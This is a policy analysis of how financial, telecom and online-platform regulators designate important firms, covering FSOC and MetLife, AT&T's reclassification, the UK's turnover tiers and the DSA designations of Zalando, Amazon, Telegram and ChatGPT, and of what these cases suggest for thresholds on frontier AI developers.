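AIG was an insurance company, not a bank, when the government rescued it in 2008. Dodd-Frank therefore created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, and let it designate individual firms outside banking. According to FSOC's 2023 guidance, a designated firm has to meet standards written by the Federal Reserve.

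Under rules from 2012, FSOC started with a numerical filter. A firm passed if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met one of five other tests, such as $20 billion in debt. FSOC then studied public information about the firms that passed, and finally asked the most worrying ones for private data.

FSOC took three years to designate its first firms, AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in July 2013. By that April, business groups had already warned of lawsuits if FSOC acted before regulators finished a rule on which firms counted as financial, according to Insurance Journal (2013). FSOC then designated Prudential Financial in September 2013 and MetLife, another insurer, in December 2014.

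MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, struck down its designation for three main reasons:

- FSOC's own guidance had said it would consider how vulnerable a firm was to financial distress. In MetLife's case it assumed the distress and asked only what would follow, without admitting that it had changed its approach.
- It assumed that MetLife's troubles would seriously hurt other firms, but didn't properly estimate their losses.
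- It refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The judge relied on a Supreme Court decision from the year before, which required an environmental agency to take costs into account.

FSOC had a serious reply to the first point. The test under Dodd-Frank is whether a firm's distress *could* threaten the country's financial stability, and a preventive power is much less useful if officials must first show that a healthy company is likely to fail. The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the case in 2018, so no higher court settled the question.

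An American agency that designated AI developers one at a time could face the same demands. It would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was, how much harm it would do and what the designation would cost the company. Unlike insurers, which have long records of losses and failures, an AI regulator would have almost none for the worst risks, so Congress would have to say clearly whether the agency must make such estimates.

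GE Capital got out of its designation by shrinking. General Electric announced in 2015 that it would sell most of the business, and by the time FSOC lifted the designation in June 2016, GE Capital had more than halved its assets, cut its short-term borrowing and given up its American banks. Regulators could count this as a success, since the company had become much less dangerous and, unlike a bank that drops its repos for one night, it stayed smaller. FSOC lifted its designation of AIG in 2017 and of Prudential in 2018.

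#### Guidance that changes with the president

In 2019, FSOC decided that it would first try to deal with risky activities across the whole industry, and would designate a firm only if that didn't work and the expected benefits justified the costs. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, recounts one objection to designating single firms, which was that their rivals could sell the same products without the extra costs. Anthropic makes a related argument about pausing alone.

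The Biden administration replaced that guidance in 2023 and made designation easier again. On March 25, 2026, FSOC proposed to restore most of the 2019 approach, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). The new version would require a cost-benefit analysis and an estimate of how likely the firm is to get into financial trouble. A Sullivan & Cromwell memo notes that both requirements are consistent with the MetLife ruling. The proposal would also have FSOC consider obstacles to economic growth when it looks for risks to financial stability.

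FSOC was still working on the final text in July, according to the US Treasury (2026). Its September 29 meeting ended with votes on a budget and minutes, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

The easier rules of 2023 hadn't produced any designations either. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* observes that FSOC has designated no firm for over a decade. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that FSOC's designations committee didn't meet once in the five years under review, although its charter requires quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that no company had been selected for designation, but this explanation is close to circular because the committee's job includes helping FSOC consider which companies to designate.

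Dodd-Frank thus tried two ways of picking firms at once. The $50 billion line automatically covered more than 30 bank holding companies until Congress changed it. The case-by-case power produced four designations, none of which is still in force. Part of the difference is that regulators already supervised the banks, while the insurers had their own state regulators and could argue that federal rules for banks didn't suit them. Even so, the record is a bad sign for an AI law that relies on officials to find and designate each developer. For this reason, the EU's presumption above 10^25 operations seems more durable than the Commission's power to designate models below that line.

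### Whether the label pays

A firm might welcome the designation if lenders took it as a promise of rescue and charged lower interest. In 2014, the US Government Accountability Office looked for such an advantage at large bank holding companies. It found that they borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones during the financial crisis, but the evidence for later years was mixed, and most of its models suggested that the advantage had shrunk or reversed. That comparison covers large banks in general, and the effect of the label is hard to separate from the effect of size, because lenders knew that JPMorgan was too big to fail long before anybody published a list.

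The firms' behaviour suggests that being designated as important hurts them more than it helps. MetLife went to court to have its designation removed, and its shares rose about 5% on the day it won. GE Capital is weaker evidence, because the business was already falling out of favour with investors when its owner broke it up. Some banks give up business every December by shrinking their balance sheets so that they look less important.

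AI developers have more mixed motives than banks. Some advertise their frontier status, whereas no bank advertises its place in the second bucket. Bank regulators can expect firms mostly to understate their importance, whether by mistake or on purpose. AI regulators also have to watch for overstatement, so they can't assume that a company that calls itself a frontier developer is one.

### What banks have to report

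The Basel Committee (2025) publishes the world totals, the figures for each bank in the sample and the cut-off score, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The figures come from banks that have audited accounts and use common definitions, and a dollar of lending at one bank is broadly comparable to a dollar at another.

AI developers have no such common definitions of compute or capability, so a formula as precise as the Basel score would give regulators results that look exact but are based on unreliable inputs.

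The banking system's early reporting would be easy to copy in AI. American banks must send the Federal Reserve a detailed report on their systemic risk every quarter once they have $100 billion in assets, long before most of them could reach the global list. The Federal Reserve uses the reports to spot other firms that may be becoming dangerous. In AI, the duty to report usually starts only at the frontier threshold. A short compute report from every developer above, say, 10^25 operations would let someone other than the developer check who had crossed 10^26.

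The timetable used for banks would be too slow for frontier AI developers. The November 2026 list rests on figures from the end of 2025, and the surcharges it sets apply from January 2028. A two-year delay is tolerable for banks because their scores usually change slowly. If the compute used in large training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, it will grow sixteenfold in that time.

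## What telecom and online platforms show about self-reported status

Telecom regulators also keep their strictest rules for the most important firms, but they judge importance by market power rather than by the damage a firm's failure would do. The European Union calls this "significant market power", and an operator that has it may have to open its network to rivals or accept limits on what it charges them. The status is relative, because an operator's power depends on how competitors and customers can respond to it.

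A 1997 directive presumed that an operator had significant market power if it held more than 25% of a telecom market in the area where it was licensed. National regulators could depart from this presumption in either direction, for instance by designating a smaller operator that controlled access to customers. But up to three operators can each hold more than 25% of one market, and if they compete hard, none may be able to raise its prices.

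In 2002, the EU replaced the presumption with dominance, a concept from competition law. A dominant firm can act largely independently of its competitors and customers. Market share is still important evidence. Under the Commission's guidelines of that year, a firm with less than 25% of the market was unlikely to be dominant on its own, concerns about dominance usually started above 40%, and a lasting share above 50% was normally strong evidence of dominance in itself.

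### Deciding what the market is

Under the EU's 2018 telecom code, a national regulator first defines the market. It then checks whether the market needs special rules, which is the case only if there are lasting barriers to entry, no trend toward competition, and problems that ordinary competition law can't fix. If so, the regulator assesses whether any firm is dominant and, if one is, chooses that firm's duties.

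The regulator normally consults the public for at least 30 days, then gives the Commission and other countries' regulators a month to comment. If the Commission has serious doubts, it can take two more months and then block the designation. These formal steps take roughly two to four months, after an analysis that can easily last a year. The regulator normally has to repeat the whole process within five years. On that schedule, an AI regulator reviewing frontier status now might have done its previous review in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

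The first step is to define the market, and this can settle the outcome. In 2007, the British regulator Ofcom examined the fees that mobile networks charge other networks for connecting calls to their customers. Jamison, Berg and Jiang (2009), in *Analyzing Telecommunications Market Competition*, recount how Ofcom defined the market by asking whether a small but lasting price rise would drive away enough business to be unprofitable.

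Suppose a network connects 1,000 minutes of calls at 10 pence a minute, and each minute costs it 6 pence. Its profit is £40. If it raises the price to 11 pence, it makes 5 pence a minute and needs only 800 minutes to earn the same £40. The rise is therefore profitable if the network loses less than 20% of its minutes. In that case, other services aren't close enough substitutes to belong in the same market.

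Only a customer's own network can connect a call to that customer, so Ofcom found no substitutes and each network had a 100% share of its own market. Ofcom also found high barriers to entry, no buyers strong enough to bargain down the fees for connecting calls, and prices above the competitive level. It concluded that every mobile network, including the smallest, had significant market power, and it controlled their fees until April 2011.

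Frontier rules are similarly sensitive to the choice of test. By CAISI's estimates, a rule with a five-month cutoff would cover Z.ai's GLM-5.2 if the test was hacking but not if it was general ability.

In European telecom, operators hold most of the data, but regulators can legally demand it and have to prove dominance themselves. An operator that wants to avoid being found dominant can argue for a wider market, in which its share is smaller, and can appeal to a court if it loses. It doesn't decide whether it is dominant, so an honest mistake about its own position doesn't affect the finding.

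### How AT&T became non-dominant

The United States used a similar distinction for long-distance telephone companies. In 1980, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) called a carrier "dominant" if it had market power, and applied its full set of regulations only to dominant carriers. AT&T was dominant. It carried over 90% of long-distance traffic and owned most of the local lines its rivals needed to reach customers. AT&T lost the local lines when the government broke it up in 1984, but it kept its dominant status.

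By the 1990s, that status was a nuisance for AT&T. The Virginian-Pilot's *FCC Frees AT&T from Rules Regarding Long-Distance Tolls* (1995) reports that AT&T had to give 45 days' notice before changing residential rates and 14 days' notice before changing business rates, while MCI and Sprint needed only one day. The FCC also capped AT&T's residential prices but not those of MCI and Sprint. AT&T complained that the long notice helped its competitors.

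In September 1993, AT&T asked the FCC to reclassify it. The FCC looked at four kinds of evidence, which Jamison and colleagues set out:

- AT&T's market share had fallen from about 90% in 1984 to 55.2% of revenue and 58.6% of minutes in 1994.
- Its rivals had spare capacity. MCI and Sprint could take over 15% of AT&T's 1993 traffic overnight at no extra capacity cost. With a third carrier, they could take almost a third within 90 days.
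- Customers switched easily. As many as 20% of AT&T's residential customers changed carriers at least once a year.
- AT&T was larger and richer than its rivals, but the FCC did not think this was enough to give it market power.

A share of nearly 60% would be strong evidence of dominance under the European guidelines. The FCC put more weight on how quickly customers could leave. In October 1995, a little over two years after the request, it voted 5–0 to reclassify AT&T as non-dominant.

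AT&T supplied much of this evidence, including the figures on switching and on its rivals' capacity. Kaserman and Mayo's *Competition and Asymmetric Regulation in Long-Distance Telecommunications*, which concluded that AT&T lacked significant market power, discloses in its first footnote that AT&T had submitted an earlier version to the FCC. Other evidence was independent, including the statistical analysis of market power that the FTC's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* presented to the FCC.

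The FCC had some reason to rely on figures from AT&T, the applicant, for its rivals' spare capacity, because those rivals could check them. MCI and Sprint opposed the reclassification and knew exactly how much spare capacity they had, yet the FCC noted that nobody disputed AT&T's figures. That is decent evidence that the figures were about right, although a phone company might also be reluctant to say publicly that its network is full.

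An AI regulator could use rivals in the same way. If a developer asked for an exemption because it was a year behind, the regulator could ask the leading companies in confidence whether that was true. They would have a commercial reason to object to a false claim, since the exemption would spare a competitor costs that they have to bear. But a good answer might require them to disclose an unreleased model, which is much more sensitive information than a telephone network's spare capacity.

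The local telephone companies, which wanted to enter the long-distance business, argued that AT&T, MCI and Sprint were raising their basic rates in step. According to the FCC's *Petition for Rulemaking to Reclassify AT&T Corp. as Having Dominant Carrier Status* (1997), the agency had answered that any such coordination was a problem of the whole industry, not of AT&T in particular. This reasoning, like an argument from marginal risk, can clear a single firm of responsibility for something several firms do together. The FCC promised to examine the industry separately.

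AT&T also made the decision easier by promising low-income customers a 15% discount for three years and light users a guaranteed rate. The FCC made both commitments binding, with possible fines or loss of licences if AT&T broke them, but said that the promises had not determined its decision.

After the FCC's reclassification freed AT&T, the burden of proof fell on anyone who wanted it regulated again. Two consumer groups asked for this in December 1996, and the FCC refused the following October because they had brought no new evidence. The same order dealt with Alaska, where an AT&T subsidiary had a legal monopoly in remote areas. AT&T replied that those areas produced less than 0.05% of the industry's revenue. The FCC kept the reclassification but left in place the subsidiary's duties for services that other carriers needed in Alaska. Brundage and colleagues suggest separate AI thresholds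 for particular risks, which would serve a similar purpose.

When the FCC ended AT&T's dominant status in international services in 1996, Commissioner James Quello wrote that keeping it would achieve nothing except "inequitably burdening AT&T", because AT&T had not caused the problems in that market. The argument is fair when the duties are meant to restrain one firm's prices. It is weaker for safety tests, which are useful even if every rival has an equally dangerous model.

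### Britain's three tiers

Britain's telecom security rules avoid most of these disputes because they classify providers by turnover. The UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), which ministers put before Parliament in June, divides providers of public networks and services into three tiers.

| Tier | Relevant turnover | What the provider owes |
|---|---|---|
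| 1 | £1 billion or more | Follow the code's detailed security measures, with the earliest deadlines |
| 2 | £50 million to just under £1 billion | Follow the same measures, with more time for some of them |
| 3 | Under £50 million, but not a micro-entity | Take appropriate and proportionate measures to meet its legal duties, with the code as an option |

Micro-entities, the smallest companies, are exempt from the detailed regulations. Providers in the top two tiers can use methods other than the code's, but Ofcom may ask them to explain why.

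Only turnover from telecom activities carried out at least partly in the UK counts. A retailer with £3 billion in sales and £60 million from a mobile service would therefore be in Tier 2. California's test for large AI developers, by contrast, counts all of a company's revenue. Ofcom uses the same definition of turnover to set its administrative fees, so providers already calculate the figure and Ofcom already collects it. A provider that understated its turnover would save on both fees and security, but its own accountants would first have to accept the false figure.

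A provider can work out its tier without knowing anything about its competitors. FCS, an industry trade body, says providers need to be able to do this in order to plan, and calls the Tier 2 requirements onerous. A company approaching £50 million in revenue therefore has some reason to stop growing or move revenue elsewhere, though there is no public evidence that any has done so.

The code makes short-term avoidance difficult. A provider stays in its existing tier until it has been outside that tier's range for at least two years, so one weak year would not move it down, nor would the bank tactic of shrinking for the reporting date. The rule also delays moves to a higher tier. Tiers already depend on old figures (turnover from 2020 determined a provider's tier for 2022/23), and the two-year wait lets a fast-growing company keep its lighter duties even longer. Like the two-year timetable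 for bank surcharges, this would be too slow for frontier AI.

Turnover is also a crude measure of how much damage a security failure would do. A small company may run equipment on which a large network depends. The rules partly address this through contracts, under which a provider that supplies another may have to take security measures equivalent to its customer's. A small AI company that hosts a leading developer's model weights could be given a similar duty without anyone having to decide whether the small company was at the frontier.

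### Counting to 45 million

Online platforms and search engines in the EU have to publish, at least every six months, the user numbers that determine their status. Under the Digital Services Act, the strictest duties, including risk assessments and independent audits, apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population. The Commission designates the services that reach this threshold, and can use other information if it doubts a company's figure. The duties start four months after the company learns of its designation. A service loses the status only after a full year below the threshold.

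The 45 million figure is a fixed threshold, though the Commission can adjust it if the EU's population changes by at least 5%.

#### Zalando's missing figures

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and also lets other sellers offer goods through a "Partner Programme". Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the Act. The Commission counted more than 83 million users. Zalando claimed around 30 million, a figure it had estimated from the partners' share of sales by value.

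The two estimates fell on opposite sides of the 45 million threshold, and the true number was probably between them. A shopper who looks at a partner's shoes and buys nothing is a user of the platform but adds nothing to sales. Zalando would be over the threshold if at least 54% of its 83 million users had seen a partner's listing. It often showed partners' products on the same page as its own, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size.

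*The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (General Court of the European Union, 2025) explains that Zalando couldn't separate the people who had seen partners' information from those who hadn't, so the Commission was entitled to count all of them. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that the lack of a common counting method led to "an incoherent, uneven application of the law".

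Zalando has a point about the method, because a company can hardly assess itself reliably if nobody has told it how to count. AI developers have the same difficulty in counting repeated calculations and synthetic data. But the court's approach gives companies a reason to collect data, since missing data counts against them. Under the same approach, an AI developer that didn't know how much compute had gone into a model would have to accept the highest plausible figure. Where a regulator must instead prove that the model is covered, poor records help the developer.

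#### Amazon accepts the count and attacks the line

Amazon published a user figure above 45 million in February 2023 and never disputed that it met the test, but it argued that applying the test to online shops was unlawful. Its first argument was that shops can't create systemic risk because, unlike banks, they aren't part of a system in which one failure spreads to others. The General Court of the European Union, in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), answered that the Act is about risks to society from services that reach a large part of the population, so whether one company's failure spreads to others is irrelevant.

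Amazon also argued that lawmakers could have chosen a gentler test, such as qualitative criteria, as in telecom law, or a presumption that companies can rebut, as the EU uses for "gatekeepers" in its Digital Markets Act. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria and rejected them because judging each case separately would take longer, cost more and create legal uncertainty. Amazon didn't dispute the extra time and cost, and the court held that these would delay the duties and use up resources the Commission needed for supervision. Amazon lost the case in November 2025.

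The judgment is a good statement of the case for a simple numerical threshold, but the court had to decide only whether the legislature's choice was manifestly inappropriate, not whether it was the best one. The EU chose differently for AI and lets a provider above the compute threshold try to rebut the presumption.

#### Telegram stays below

Telegram, a messaging service, reported about 41 million EU users in February 2024, 9% below the 45 million threshold. According to press reports that August, the Commission was looking into whether the company had understated its numbers. Telegram then stopped giving an exact figure and said that the parts of its service covered by the rules had significantly fewer than 45 million users. It was still not a designated service in 2025.

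Telegram may well be right, because the total includes people who read its public channels but not people who only use private messages. Outsiders can estimate how many people have installed the app, but only Telegram knows how many of them read the channels. Zalando's defeat suggests that a vague answer might not protect a company that cannot separate the users who count from those who don't. But the Commission needs a reliable figure for Telegram's overall number of users before it can use that argument.

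#### ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and it has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation is based on ChatGPT's reach, not its capability. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the total number of designated services at 28. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, notes that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot among them.

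OpenAI itself reported the decisive number. For the six months to March 2025, it reported about 41 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, just under the threshold. The figure rose to 120.4 million for the next six months and to 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold, for the six months to March 2026.

The Commission still took about ten months after the 120.4 million figure to designate ChatGPT. In April, *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act* (Chandler, 2026) relayed a German newspaper's report that the decision was days away. The Commission designated Amazon's shop only 67 days after Amazon published its count. Neither company disputed its number of users, so that can't explain the difference. It took longer to settle what kind of service ChatGPT was. Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*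 describes the main question as whether ChatGPT's search function was a separate service or part of the whole.

Vermeulen and Lemoine have argued since 2023 that ChatGPT could count as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), because the Act's definition covers services that let users search "in principle, all websites". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), they point out that only some of ChatGPT's users use search. The distinction between search users and all users did not affect whether ChatGPT crossed the threshold for designation, but it may greatly affect which of ChatGPT's other functions OpenAI has to assess.

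### Market share and a lead in capability

Telecom regulators can at least agree roughly on how large a firm is. FCC (1999) calculated long-distance market shares from the revenues that carriers reported to it, and found that AT&T's share had fallen to just under half by 1997. The share did vary with the measure used. Around the time of the reclassification, AT&T had 55.2% of revenue and 58.6% of minutes, but only 40% to 45% of transmission capacity by Kaserman and Mayo's figures. But AT&T was a very large carrier on every measure, and the highest figure is less than one and a half times the lowest. By contrast, DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of how far behind V4 was differed by a factor of four.

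Part of the reason is that a firm's revenue is also recorded outside the firm. A customer's payment to AT&T appears in the customer's accounts too, and auditors check both. Market shares also have to add up to 100%, so if every carrier claimed to be small, the claims would conflict with the size of the market. Benchmark scores do not add up to a fixed total, so if ten developers all said they were a year behind the leader, adding up their scores would not reveal that one of them was wrong.

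Training compute falls between telecom and online platforms in how easily outsiders can check it. The number of AI chips in the world limits total use, and cloud companies know what they have rented out. But a regulator that knew how many chips a developer had would still need to know how many it used to train a single model, and for how long.

Market share and user numbers also describe products that people already use. An unreleased model has no customers, so Anthropic's internal Model 2 would have zero users under the Digital Services Act. A test of reach can identify the services that affect the most people, but not the developer with the most advanced model.
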